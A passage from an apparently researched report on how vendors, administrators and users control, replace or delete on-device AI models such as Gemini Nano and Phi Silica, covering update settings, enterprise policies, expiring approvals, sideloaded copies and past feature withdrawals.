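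A device that is online only briefly may get a settings file long before it gets a new model. Suppose someone opens Chrome for ten minutes a week on a connection of 20 megabits a second, where a 4 GB model takes about 27 minutes to download. If Chrome waits its usual six minutes each time, only four minutes are left, so the download will take seven weeks. Android phones retry an unfinished system update over the next few days, according to Google's *Check & update your Android version*.

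Some computers are offline on purpose, for instance in laboratories that handle secret or dangerous material. Nobody will connect such a machine to the internet just to update a model. Staff can bring updates in on a drive, but they have to know that the model has been withdrawn and choose to apply the update.

### Networks and disk space

Chrome won't update the model over a metered connection, so a household that gets its internet through a mobile phone could keep an old model for years while still receiving Chrome's settings. Google could disable that household's model but not replace it.

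Network filters are less predictable because they may block one server and allow another. Apple's *Update your iPhone or iPad* warns that a VPN or proxy may keep a device from contacting the update servers. Some workplace networks also decrypt connections to inspect them, and Apple's services reject those connections. A laptop that cannot update on one network may update normally on another.

A full disk stops a system update until someone frees space, though an iPhone can offer to remove apps temporarily and reinstall them afterwards. Chrome deletes its model when space runs low, so a shortage is more likely to remove an old model than to preserve it. Google does not explain what happens to an update on an Android phone that lacks room for both the old and new versions.

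### The rules for refusing updates

Windows lets users pause updates for up to 35 days. The July 2026 update added a calendar for choosing the end date, according to Digital Trends' *Windows users can finally pick when updates stop with Microsoft’s latest patch*. Tom's Hardware reported that users can extend the pause as often as they like, but Microsoft's *Pause updates in Windows* says the new end date can never be more than 35 days away. Someone who wants to avoid updates for a year has to extend the pause at least ten times, and updates resume if they forget.

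While updates are paused, Windows does not download or install updates that might require a restart. A pause may also delay a Known Issue Rollback, which Microsoft delivers as an update that can require a restart. A new version of Phi Silica would probably be delayed too. Even if it needed no restart, Phi Silica requires the latest cumulative update, which the paused PC would soon lack.

If an iPhone's owner turns off automatic updates, they stay off until the owner turns them back on. According to Apple's *Install software updates for iPhone and iPad*, users choose when to update unless an organisation manages the device. A separate switch controls "System Files", which improve features without changing the software version, so an owner can refuse new versions of iOS and still accept these files. Apple does not specify whether they include its AI models. If they do, Apple could replace a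 model on a phone whose owner refuses iOS updates, although it has so far documented new models only in those updates.

Users can also remove an installed Background Security Improvement. If Apple used one of these patches to withdraw a model, users could undo the withdrawal from the settings menu.

Android installs most system updates automatically. On Google's Pixel phones, they take effect at the next restart, so an owner can delay them by not restarting the phone. Doing so shouldn't delay a new version of Gemini Nano, which arrives through AICore. AICore used to update through the Play Store like an ordinary app, but since June 2026 its updates have come with Android's System Services, according to jetstream.blog. Turning off automatic app updates may therefore no longer stop AICore from updating.

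Home users have the least control over Chrome updates. If someone sets a Windows PC at home never to check for Chrome updates, or to check less than once every 77 hours, the updater still checks every 77 hours, according to The Chromium Projects' *Turning Off Auto Updates in Google Chrome*. On Linux, the system's package manager handles Chrome updates. Google's *Manage Chrome updates (Windows)* adds that policies against updating work only on computers managed by an organisation. Even on those computers, turning off browser updates does not stop components from updating. Blocking component updates requires a separate policy, and Google exempts some components from it. A browser stuck on an old version may therefore still receive a new model.

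### The end of support

A vendor eventually stops updating old products, whatever their owners want. These are the current dates for some of the systems that matter here.

| Product | End of updates |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 14 October 2025, or 12 October 2027 for security updates on enrolled home PCs |
| Windows 11 version 24H2, Home and Pro | 13 October 2026 |
| Windows 11 version 25H2, Home and Pro | 12 October 2027 |
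| Pixel 8 and later | 7 years after release |
| Pixel 6 and 7 series, and the first Pixel Fold | 5 years after release |
| Chrome on Windows 10 | No date set |
| Chrome on macOS 12 | Chrome 150 is the last version |

Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* gives the Windows 10 dates, and its *Windows 11 Home and Pro* gives the date for version 24H2. Notebookcheck gives the date for 25H2. Apple publishes no end dates in its update guides, but it warns that it does not fix every known security problem in older systems.

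*Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) put Windows 10's share of Windows PCs at 16.9% in July 2026. StatCounter's figure for February was 26.27%, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026*, but the two may not be comparable. Neither figure is a good guide to how many copies of an AI model are beyond the reach of an update or deletion. Phi Silica runs on Copilot+ PCs, which come with Windows 11. Gemini Nano can run in Chrome on Windows 10, and Google's *Chrome browser system requirements* sets no date for ending support there, so such a PC could get a new model from Google long after its last update from Microsoft.

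Support for Windows 11 version 24H2, which is more relevant to Phi Silica, ended for home users on 13 October 2026. Microsoft automatically starts an upgrade on consumer PCs still running it after that date, so most should move to a newer version with little effort from their owners. A PC may stay on 24H2 if its owner keeps pausing updates.

The Pixel 5a and earlier models, which Google no longer updates, never had Gemini Nano. AICore first appeared on the Pixel 8 series in 2023, and those phones should get updates until 2030. For other Android phones, when updates end depends on the manufacturer.

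When Google stops supporting an old operating system, Chrome keeps working on it. On macOS 12, Chrome shows a warning that it "will not update any further", according to 9to5Mac's *PSA*. If Google stopped supporting a system on which many people had Gemini Nano, it could no longer fix the runtime or add a missing kill switch. An existing kill switch might still work, as long as the old browser fetched settings and Google kept sending them.

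A vendor can make exceptions after it ends support. Chrome 109, released in January 2023, was the last version for Windows Server 2012, but Google promised to issue critical fixes for it where feasible until October 2023. Google could make a similar exception to deal with a dangerous model, provided the old software still contacted its servers.

### Refusing updates and keeping a withdrawn model

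People have good reasons to refuse updates. Android Authority's *Automatic Updates on iPhone* mentions new bugs, slower performance on older phones and unwelcome redesigns. Microsoft suggests pausing updates before a trip or an important presentation. Data costs matter too, since a 4 GB model would use up 40% of a 10 GB monthly mobile plan. Some people block a vendor's servers because they don't want their computer to send data to the vendor.

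Most of these people probably aren't attached to a particular version of an AI model. They might accept a withdrawal if it didn't come with a redesign, a restart or a large download. A vendor can therefore reach more of their devices by keeping the withdrawal order small and separate from other updates.

A separate order doesn't help with people who want to keep the withdrawn model, perhaps because the new one refuses requests that the old one answered. They will block any update that removes it, however convenient. There are probably far fewer of them than people who miss updates for other reasons, but they matter more if the vendor withdrew the model because someone could misuse it. The vendor can't easily tell the two groups apart, because a device that has stopped contacting its servers looks the same in either case. Overriding everyone's update settings would mostly affect people with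 no interest in the old model.

A vendor deletes a model remotely by sending an instruction to a program on the user's machine. Someone with full control of that machine can stop the program from running, block its connections or prevent it from changing the file. The program can erase the copy it manages, but it may miss others. Signatures don't prevent the use of an old model, because they only prove that the file is genuine. Phones and locked-down computers give their owners less control, which makes keeping the file harder.

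### Permission that expires

A kill switch fails if the device never receives the command. The main technical answer is to make the model stop unless the device keeps receiving permission to run it. Rented films and subscription software often work this way.

The vendor signs an approval for one version of the model, with an expiry date. Before loading the weights, the runtime checks the signature, the version and the date. While the device is online, it fetches a new approval every day. To withdraw the model, the vendor stops issuing approvals for that version.

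If an approval lasts *L* days and a device last renewed it *a* days before the withdrawal, the device can run the model for at most *L* − *a* days after the withdrawal. With *L* = 30, a device that goes offline has the following limits.

| Last renewal | Longest run after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Just before the withdrawal | 30 days |
| 10 days before | 20 days |
| 29 days before | 1 day |
| 45 days before | None, because the approval had already expired |

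A disconnected copy can therefore run for at most 30 days, whereas a kill switch sets no limit on how long it can run offline. The vendor should still send an order to disable the model, because devices that are online could otherwise keep using their last approval for up to 30 days.

No vendor of an on-device model seems to have documented a system like this, and no published research seems to propose using one to withdraw models from consumer devices. The closest example is Chrome's rule that deletes Gemini Nano after 30 days without eligibility. But Google does not describe this as a signed approval, and eligibility can depend on whether anyone uses the model, so the rule may remove unused copies and leave those in regular use.

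The most obvious problem with expiring permission is that it limits offline use, which is one of the main reasons to put a model on the device. If approvals lasted 30 days, someone who spent six weeks at sea would lose the model partway through the trip even if nothing was wrong with it, along with any scam detection that depended on it. A 90-day approval would cover the trip, but it would also let a withdrawn model run for up to 90 days. For isolated sites, the vendor could let staff bring in new approvals on a drive.

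The system also depends on the vendor's server. With 30-day approvals and daily renewal, an outage would have to last about 29 days before it stopped a device that had been online every day. With two-day approvals, devices would start losing the model after about a day. A signing mistake could have the same effect as an outage. If the vendor went out of business and nobody took over the server, every copy would stop.

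Renewal also reveals to the server that a device at a certain internet address is in use and probably has the model. The vendor could limit this by publishing one approval file for all devices, so that the request need not identify the device. Sharing the file would not extend anyone's permission, since every copy expires on the same date. But with a single approval, the vendor would learn less about how many devices still had the old model.

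The runtime also needs a clock that the owner cannot set back. Otherwise, an expired approval may look valid again, and the 30-day limit no longer holds. The runtime could store the latest date it has recorded and reject any earlier one, or use a clock in protected hardware. These measures make cheating harder, but a clock fault could then turn the model off for a user who has not tampered with it.

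Permission that expires has no effect on weights that someone has copied and runs with different software, because that software doesn't check for approval. The vendor could encrypt the weights and supply the key with each approval, but the device has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone with full control of the device may be able to save the decrypted weights then.

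## Devices managed by employers and schools

Employers and schools usually have the final say over the settings on work laptops and school tablets. They enrol each device in a management system, and an administrator then sends it settings, called policies, that the user cannot change. On Windows, administrators often use Group Policy, which distributes settings to the computers on an organisation's network, or a cloud service such as Microsoft's Intune. Google has an online Admin console for Chrome. With these systems, an administrator can turn off features, remove software and decide when updates arrive.

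When the vendor and the administrator disagree, the administrator usually prevails on copies that are already installed, because the administrator can block the channels that carry the vendor's commands. Vendors built these controls themselves, partly because organisations want to test changes before their staff get them. No administrator can prevent a vendor from withdrawing a model from download.

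### Deleting the model from Chrome and Edge

Administrators can control Chrome's on-device model through the GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings policy. If they set it to 0 or leave it unset, Chrome downloads the model automatically. If they set it to 1, Chrome stops downloading the model and deletes any existing copy. This is Chrome's description of the policy, as quoted by another developer in Li's thread about the vanished model.

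The US Defense Department requires the second setting. STIG Viewer's *GenAI local foundational model must be disabled* (2025) reproduces the rule, which comes from the department's security guide for Chrome on Windows and treats any other value as a medium-severity fault. An inspector looks up the policy in Chrome or in the Windows registry, the system's database of settings. This check confirms that the policy has reached the computer, but not that the model's weights have been deleted. If nobody has opened Chrome since the setting changed, the computer would presumably pass with 4 GB of weights still on its disk.

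Microsoft's Edge browser, which shares Chromium's code, has a policy with the same name. According to Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model*, the policy deletes an installed model and takes effect without a restart, so an administrator can remove the model while Edge is open. It works on Windows, macOS and, since version 147, Android, but not on iPhones.

Google tells administrators that changes to Chrome's generative AI settings usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone. An administrator has a list of enrolled devices, so copies of a model are much easier to count than they are across Chrome as a whole. Intune shows whether each device has applied a new set of policies, failed to apply it or not yet checked in. The administrator can therefore identify each device that has not applied the change, which a vendor usually cannot do.

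Organisations that do not set the policy get the model. Google's *Managing generative AI in the browser with Chrome Enterprise* (2025) presents the policy as a way to ensure that browsers have the model, because local processing is faster and sends less data to servers. Another policy, GenAiDefaultSettings, sets the default for Chrome's AI features, including future ones. Google lists it separately from the policy for the model, so a school that used it to turn off the features might still have the weights on its computers.

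### Keeping Google's orders out

An administrator can also keep the model and block Google's attempts to withdraw it. Google can turn features off remotely through settings called Chrome Variations. According to Google's *Manage the Chrome variations framework*, organisations can accept all changes to these settings, only critical fixes, or none. Google advises against accepting none because that could keep out urgent security fixes.

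With the middle choice, Chrome accepts changes, including rollbacks, that Google considers critical for security or stability, and refuses experiments and gradual rollouts. Google would probably consider it critical to disable a model that attackers were exploiting. It might not consider it critical to disable a model that wrote misleading summaries, since these wouldn't make the browser less secure or stable.

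To block a replacement model, an administrator has to use the policy that turns off component updates. The separate policy that blocks Chrome Variations doesn't do this, because Variations doesn't deliver the weights.

In Edge, Microsoft exempts several kinds of component from the component update policy, including those with no executable code. According to the descriptions of the model policy in both browsers, however, turning off component updates also stops the model from downloading, even though a file of weights might seem to qualify for that exemption. The descriptions do not specify whether it also deletes a copy already on the device. If it does not, a company that turned off component updates after the model arrived would keep the old version and could not receive a corrected one.

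Google says administrators can also hold Chrome at a chosen version or return it to one of the three latest major releases. If Google disabled a model by changing the browser's code, going back to an earlier release could undo the change. Google now releases a major version every two weeks, so three releases cover only about six weeks, less than they used to.

### Windows policies for AI features

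Microsoft's policies mostly control features rather than models. The strictest defaults are for Recall, which regularly saves pictures of the screen and analyses them on the PC so the user can search them later. According to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, Recall is disabled and removed by default on managed PCs. An administrator can make it available, but only the user can choose to start saving pictures. If the administrator later withdraws permission, Windows deletes the saved pictures and removes Recall's files, which requires a restart.

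Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI*, a reference for administrators, is less clear about the default. It describes Recall as disabled if nobody has configured the policy, but mentions removing the files only for cases where an administrator has explicitly turned Recall off. A company that wants the files gone would be safer explicitly turning Recall off through the policy than relying on the default.

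Other policies turn off the image generation tools in Paint, an AI search assistant in the Settings app, and Click to Do, which analyses what is on the screen. The policies are for the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows, and Microsoft was still limiting some of them to test versions. Notebookcheck pointed out that Microsoft's list does not include the Home edition, and found no policy for the AI functions in the Photos app.

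Microsoft also has a policy for uninstalling the Copilot app, its general AI assistant. The policy has been broadly available since 14 April 2026, according to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026). It removes the app only if the user did not install it, has not opened it for 28 days and also has the Microsoft 365 version. These conditions make sense for clearing away unused software, but they would make the policy almost useless for withdrawing a faulty app, because everyone who had recently used it would keep it.

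Microsoft's list of policies does not seem to include one that deletes Phi Silica. An administrator can turn off features such as Click to Do, but other apps may still be able to call the model. In Chrome, by contrast, one setting removes Gemini Nano.

These policies don't apply to a laptop that an employee owns and the employer doesn't manage. Recall is available by default on such a PC if the hardware supports it, but the owner has to opt in before it saves anything. Microsoft says its management services have no built-in rule for restricting access to company data based on Recall.

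### Deferring Windows updates

Organisations can defer Windows quality updates, the regular packages of fixes, for up to 30 days after release. According to Microsoft's *Configure Windows Update client policies*, they can defer feature updates for up to 365 days and pause either kind for 35 days. Many administrators install an update on a small group of PCs first, then on the rest if nothing goes wrong.

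Deferring cumulative updates by 30 days could delay a new version of Phi Silica by much more than 30 days. Microsoft requires a PC to have the latest cumulative update before it can install the model, and usually publishes one on the second Tuesday of each month, four or five weeks after the last. If the gap is four weeks, the next update comes out two days before the PC can install the previous one, so the PC never has the latest. If the gap is five weeks, the PC has the latest update from day 30 to day 35.

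Taken literally, the requirement would therefore let such a PC receive a new version of Phi Silica only during a few short periods a year. Microsoft may accept a slightly older cumulative update in practice, but the 30-day deferral would probably still apply to the model's own update.

Microsoft lists a class of updates that organisations cannot defer, and could presumably put an urgent model replacement in that class. In September 2026 it also began giving users of Windows Autopatch, its service for automating updates, separate approval settings for urgent updates released outside the monthly schedule (*Microsoft's More control for Windows Autopatch updates*). A company could use these settings to accept an emergency fix immediately while holding back routine updates.

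An administrator's block also depends on Microsoft's software, which sometimes fails to enforce it. ITPro's *Intune flaw pushed Windows 11 upgrades on blocked devices* describes a fault that upgraded PCs despite policies against it. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Windows Autopatch Bug Installing Restricted Drivers on Windows 11* reports that a similar fault installed restricted drivers on some PCs in the European Union, and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. These accidents suggest that Microsoft could deliberately override some of its customers' policies, though it would lose a good deal of trust.

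### Applying a Known Issue Rollback

Home PCs get a Known Issue Rollback automatically, but on a managed PC an administrator has to apply it.

Microsoft's *How to use Group Policy to deploy a Known Issue Rollback* describes how administrators can roll back a faulty change to Windows. The administrator downloads and installs a template for the affected version of Windows, which adds a policy that controls the faulty change. The administrator then sets the policy to "Disabled" and assigns it to the PCs. The PCs should receive the policy within 90 to 120 minutes, and the rollback takes effect when they restart. Intune needs a different procedure, with a separate profile for each version of Windows.

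Microsoft announces these templates in its release notes and on a status page. According to Microsoft, an administrator can request a template if a fault has none. A managed PC may therefore get a rollback sooner than a home PC, for which Microsoft allows 24 hours, but only if the administrator notices the announcement and acts on it. Otherwise, the PC keeps running the faulty code until a later update fixes it.

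### Apple devices and Android phones

Apple lets organisations turn off individual Apple Intelligence features, such as its writing tools and image generator, on devices they manage. Organisations can also delay system updates by up to 90 days. Apple documents new model versions only in system updates, so the delay would probably hold back a replacement model too.

Turning the features off does not seem to delete the models. RemoveMacAI, a free removal tool for macOS 27, applies Apple's restrictions, then removes the model files in a separate step. Administrators of Apple devices can disable the features across an organisation, but may have no official way to free the storage or make sure the weights are gone.

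On an employee's own Android phone, the employer usually manages only a work profile, a separate area for work apps and data. AICore serves the whole phone, so an employer that controls only the work profile probably can't withdraw Gemini Nano. Google does not seem to have documented a management policy for AICore itself. An employer that manages the entire phone can usually disable its apps and might be able to disable AICore too, but some of the phone's own features would also stop working.

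### A faulty model on a Friday

Suppose a company has 2,000 Copilot+ PCs, all with Gemini Nano in Chrome. It has blocked Chrome Variations and defers Windows updates for 30 days, but has not changed Chrome's other update settings. Late on a Friday, Google discovers a serious fault in Gemini Nano and sends an order to disable it. The table shows what would happen to that order, to the alternatives, and to the orders Microsoft might send if the fault were in Phi Silica or the Windows code around it.

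| Order | Result at this company |
|---|---|
| Google disables Gemini Nano through Chrome Variations | The order never arrives |
| Google sends a replacement for Gemini Nano | PCs start downloading it when people open Chrome, mostly on Monday |
| Google disables the model in a new version of Chrome | The change arrives with the next browser update |
| Microsoft sends a replacement for Phi Silica | Probably after 30 days at the earliest |
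| Microsoft issues a Known Issue Rollback | Nothing happens until the administrator applies it |
| The administrator deletes Gemini Nano by policy | PCs that are on delete it the same evening, and most of the rest on Monday |

On Monday morning, employees open Chrome and the faulty model runs as before, assuming the feature is on by default. The company has blocked a settings change of a few kilobytes, but its PCs will still download a 4 GB replacement as soon as Google releases one. For 2,000 PCs, that is 8 terabytes, which would take about 18 hours to download over a shared office connection of one gigabit per second with no other traffic.

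The result would be better if the company had chosen to accept only critical fixes and Google classed the order as critical. Most PCs would then fetch the new settings on Monday morning and apply them the next time someone restarted Chrome, perhaps on Tuesday.

If Microsoft introduced the Phi Silica fault in an update two weeks ago, the company's 30-day deferral has probably kept it off these PCs. If the fault has been in the model for months, the deferral will keep it there for at least another 30 days. A Known Issue Rollback could be faster if the fault is in Windows code rather than the weights. If the administrator saw Microsoft's notice at nine on Monday and had the policy ready by ten, the PCs should receive the policy by noon and apply it after a restart.

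The administrator can remove Gemini Nano without waiting for either vendor. If they change Chrome's model policy on Friday evening, Chrome would delete the weights from every PC that is still on, and from the others when someone next opens Chrome. Most of the remaining copies would be on laptops whose users were away. Once Google had a corrected model, the administrator would have to change the policy back, and each PC would have to download the model again.

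Google could therefore achieve more at this company by contacting the administrator than by sending another order to its PCs. Microsoft already lets administrators sign up for notices about known faults in Windows. In a notice about a dangerous model, the vendor would need to name the policy that removes the model and explain that the vendor's own order may not have arrived.

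## Copies outside the vendor's delivery service

When an administrator deletes Gemini Nano from a company's PCs, Chrome removes only the copy it manages. If an employee has installed a transcription app with its own model or downloaded an open-weight model, those models stay. These are sideloaded models, meaning that a user or an app put them on the device without the delivery service of the platform owner (the company behind the operating system, such as Google for Android or Apple for the iPhone). Control over a sideloaded model depends mostly on how it got onto the device.

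### Four kinds of copy

Some apps from official stores come with a model built in, which the developer replaces by releasing a new version of the app. This works well for small models, but Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026), in *Gemini Nano on Android*, put the smallest useful language models at about 1 GB, which is a lot to add to an app.

An app can instead download its model from the developer's own server after installation. The developer has to write the code to replace and delete the model, but can then replace it without releasing a new version of the app, as Google does with Chrome.

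A user can also download an open-weight model and run it in a general-purpose program such as LM Studio or Ollama. The publisher can offer a better version, but the user decides whether to download it, and the old file stays until the user deletes it.

Someone may copy a vendor's model out of its protected folder. The vendor can still delete the original, but that doesn't affect the copy. A copy of Gemini Nano taken from Chrome may be hard to use, because Google's runtime for it is closed-source. Apple also put copies of its own model outside its delivery service when it gave developers a toolkit for training adapters.

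| Copy | Who can replace it | Who can disable it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a store app | The developer, with a new version of the app | The developer, if the app checks a remote setting; sometimes the platform owner | The user, by removing the app; the developer, with a new version; sometimes the platform owner |
| Downloaded from the developer's server | The developer, when the app is online | The developer, if the app checks a remote setting; sometimes the platform owner | The user, by removing the app; the developer, if the app has code for it; sometimes the platform owner |
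| Open weights in a general program | The user | The user; others only by blocking the program | The user |
| Copied from a vendor's folder | Whoever holds the copy | Whoever holds the copy | Whoever holds the copy |

The company that trained a model often has no direct control over copies that others distribute. If a developer puts Google's open model Gemma in an iPhone app, the developer can replace the model and Apple can act against the app, but Google can only ask them to do so.

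### Acting against the app

The platform owner's simplest option is to remove the app from its store. This prevents new installations but leaves installed copies working. When Apple removed the game Fortnite from its App Store in August 2020, people who already had it could keep playing but couldn't get the next update. Removing an app that contains a faulty model could likewise keep the fault on phones that already have the app for longer, by blocking the update that would replace the model, unless the app gets its model from the developer's server.

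On Android, Google's Play Protect service checks installed apps, including those from outside Google's store, and can disable or remove harmful ones. In March 2011 Google remotely removed a group of malicious apps from people's phones. Removing an app normally also deletes its private storage, including any model kept there, but not a weights file that the user has saved in the phone's Downloads folder.

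In 2008, Apple's chief executive Steve Jobs confirmed that the company had built a way to disable iPhone apps remotely, but Apple does not seem to have used it publicly on an app from its store.

Apple has disabled apps by revoking the certificates that prove who signed them. In January 2019 it revoked the certificate that Facebook used for its employees' internal apps, after Facebook had used it to distribute a research app to consumers. The internal apps stopped opening on employees' iPhones until Apple restored Facebook's access. Apple can also revoke a Mac developer's certificate, and macOS blocks the developer's apps from opening once it detects the revocation.

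Revoking a developer's certificate can stop installed apps from working, which removing an app from the store can't. But the certificate covers whole apps, and one developer may sign many of them, so revoking it to withdraw one model can disable other apps too. When Apple revoked Facebook's certificate, employees lost harmless internal apps along with the one Apple objected to.

### Android's developer verification

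Android developers generally create their own signing certificates, so no central authority can revoke them. Google is now adding a different check, called developer verification, in which developers confirm their identity with Google and register their apps. Android restricts the installation of unregistered apps on devices Google has certified.

Android's developer verification protections began on 30 September 2026 at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google will extend them to every country from January 2027. The worldwide rollout will start with seven distributors, including Google Play, and expand over several months to every source of apps. Registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installations.

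These rules cover installing and updating an app, not running it. Testers Community points out that apps already on a phone will stay there. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, an unregistered app can't receive updates unless the user has completed a special setup or installs them with ADB, a developer tool.

If Google used registration to act against an app with a faulty model, phones that already had the app would keep the model and could block an update that corrected it. The developer might still be able to replace the model if the app downloads it from the app's own server.

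Google also couldn't use registration to find which apps contained a faulty model, because the programme collects no information about an app's content or functions. A registered general-purpose app can load any weights file the user chooses. Registration does give Google a verified person or company to contact about almost any app, and asking them to replace the model may work better than blocking their updates.

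Users can get around the restriction through what Google calls the advanced flow. They turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait a day and then verify their identity with a fingerprint, face or PIN. After that, they can install unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The delay is a sensible defence against scammers, who rely on hurrying their victims, but much less of an obstacle to someone determined to keep using a withdrawn model.

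### Changing the runtime

A platform owner could also change the software that runs the model. Google offers the LiteRT-LM runtime to Android developers who want to use their own models. Apps usually include their own copy of such a runtime, so a change by Google would reach an app only when its developer released a new version.

Apple has more influence when an app relies on a runtime built into the operating system. Before such an app can use a model in Apple's .aimodel format, the system has to prepare the source file for that device, which Apple calls specialising it. In *Specialized models across OS updates*, an Apple engineer told a developer that a prepared model works only with the exact major and minor system version that produced it. Updating from version 27.1 to 27.2 therefore invalidates it.

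By itself, this is mostly an inconvenience rather than a way for Apple to withdraw other companies' models. If the app has kept the source file, it can prepare the same model again after the update, though the user has to wait.

Apple also allows apps to delete the source file to save space. An app that has done this must download the model again after a system update, which gives its developer some control over the model. Suppose a developer removes a faulty model from its server, but its app has no code to delete the copies already on phones. A phone without the source file loses the model when it installs the next system update, and can't get it back from the developer. A phone that stays on the old system keeps using the model.

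Apple would gain the same control only if it changed the system to refuse to prepare a particular model. It could try to recognise the source file by its hash, but altering a single weight would change the hash while barely affecting the model's answers. Refusing every model from one developer would be harder to evade but would also block that developer's harmless models. Apple does not seem to have documented either kind of refusal.

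### Weights in independent open software

Remote update, deletion and disablement work on apps, or on runtimes that the platform owner controls. A weights file is only data. An operating system may check a program's signature before running it, but any program that runs and has permission to read the weights can open them.

Open-source runtimes such as llama.cpp don't need approval from a model's publisher to run it. If Microsoft blocked a popular build of llama.cpp on Windows, a user who controls the computer could recompile the published code or move the weights to a computer running Linux. An old copy of the runtime would also keep working offline, because it doesn't check for permission that can expire.

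Searching people's computers for the file would be intrusive and unreliable. Users often convert weights to another format or round them more coarsely to save memory, which produces a file with a different hash even though the model is recognisably the same. The publisher can take down its own download page, but not the copies on other websites or people's backup drives.

Phones are more restrictive. An iPhone app needs a valid signature, so Apple could stop a general program from running there. The user could still move the weights to a laptop.

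Many copies may be beyond vendors' reach. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma had passed one billion downloads by August 2026. The number of devices with a copy may be different, because one person can download several versions and automated systems may download the same file repeatedly. People can also share copies without adding to the total. Even if only one download in 100 led to a copy that someone kept, there would be 10 million copies.

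Small open-weight models now run on ordinary phones and laptops. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes how developers added language models to a mobile app, reports that Gemma 4 E2B takes up about 2.6 GB and needs 8 GB of memory, while the larger Gemma 4 E4B takes up 3.65 GB and needs 12 GB. The developers rejected E4B as too large but used E2B for their app's premium tier. Laptops can run bigger models. Gemma 4 12B, which Google released in June 2026, runs with 16 GB of memory and is available through LM Studio and Ollama, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル「Gemma 4 12B」発表、メモリー16GBで動作するAIモデル* (2026).

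### How well apps protect their models

A model can end up outside its developer's control without being openly published. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on mobile AI security, describes shipping a model to people's devices as moving it "outside the developer-controlled boundary". Developers can encrypt the weights, but several studies have found that many don't.

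*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) analysed 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and US markets and found that 41% of those with on-device models did not protect them. Among 63,121 apps from Google Play, *THEMIS* (2025) found 403 that contained models in TFLite, a Google format for mobile devices. Those apps held 1,345 unencrypted models (about 98%) and 21 encrypted ones.

These figures do not show that protection got worse between the two studies, because the 41% is a share of apps, while the 98% is a share of models in one format, from app categories related to computer vision. Most of the models in the newer study were also under 30 MB, far smaller than the language models that phones now run.

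Apple leaves some of its own models readable too. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files from several Apple systems and found readable weights in 368 (32%). The figure is only a rough guide because the study counted copies from different systems separately and some of its checks for readable weights were loose. The files were for narrow tasks such as filtering text messages and did not include Apple's main language model.

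These findings are better evidence of how easily someone could obtain a copy than of how many people have done so. Few people would have a reason to keep an old text-message filter, but a developer who plans to withdraw a more useful model should allow for the possibility that someone has already copied it.

### Gemini Nano and Gemma

Google has much more control over copies of Gemini Nano than over copies of the closely related Gemma models, because it delivers Nano through AICore but publishes Gemma's weights for anyone to keep. Gemini Nano 4 Fast is based on Gemma 4 E2B and Gemini Nano 4 Full on E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). Chou and Chang (2026) say in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that Nano adds further performance optimisations, but they don't say how much its weights differ from Gemma's.

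A phone can have both Gemini Nano, which Google delivers through AICore, and a separate copy of Gemma inside an app. In July 2026 Google released a version of Gemma 4 E2B that runs on the chip in its Pixel phones and that developers can use in their own apps, as Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*. Replacing Nano through AICore would not replace a copy of Gemma inside one of those apps.

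Google can control even Gemma when it arrives through AICore. Developers who join a preview programme can download Gemma 4 that way, and the setting for this reached the Pixel 11 in November, according to *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開* (石井, 2026). On phones without AICore, developers can test the same models in Google's AI Edge Gallery app. Google could presumably replace the preview copies through AICore, but would need to change the AI Edge Gallery app to handle the copies there.

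Suppose a certain phrase gets scam messages past Nano 4. If Google introduced the weakness while adapting Gemma for Android, Gemma may not have it, and replacing Nano 4 through AICore could fix the problem on every phone that receives the new version. If the weakness comes from Gemma, the replacement would still fix the apps that share Nano, but developers who had put Gemma in their own apps would have to update them separately, and people running Gemma on laptops would have to replace it themselves.

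Scammers could also use the open weights to look for weaknesses in Gemma and then try them on phones with Nano. Researchers could use the same weights to find the weaknesses first and report them to Google. This would help people whose phones receive the fix, but publishing the details could put anyone still using the old model at greater risk.

For scam detection, replacing Nano would probably be worthwhile even if all the Gemma copies stayed in use, because most people rely on the detector that came with their phone. Replacing Nano, or even deleting it from every phone, would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse of the weights, because someone could use Gemma instead.

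## What vendors did when on-device AI features went wrong

Google, Apple and Microsoft have each pulled an AI feature after complaints. In every well-documented case, the company either held the feature back before release or stopped it from running. There seems to be no public case of a vendor deleting a local model from people's devices, or rushing out a replacement, because the model itself was faulty.

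Microsoft's Recall, Apple's notification summaries and Google's Take a Message ran on the device. Google's Daily Hub and the part of Apple's Dictation that went wrong in 2025 may have run on a server, so those two cases may not be evidence about on-device AI.

### Recall

On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, its searchable record of what has been on a PC's screen. According to SC Media, customers and security experts quickly objected because an intruder might be able to look through nearly everything the owner had done on the PC.

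The new PCs were due to go on sale on 18 June with a preview of Recall. Five days earlier, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that the preview would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test early versions of Windows. The delay must have been embarrassing, because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had talked in May of a "new era" of computers that anticipate what people want (ABC News, *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall feature on new Windows computers*).

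Within 24 days of announcing Recall, Microsoft decided to delay it. No copies were in general use, so Microsoft only had to change its release plan. The case is therefore better evidence that Microsoft will delay a prominent feature under pressure than that it can withdraw one already in use.

Recall later returned as an opt-in feature. If it goes wrong again, Microsoft should be able to withdraw it more easily, because Windows can now remove Recall's files and already does so by default on managed PCs. The removal code doesn't appear to affect Phi Silica.

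### Apple's summaries of the news

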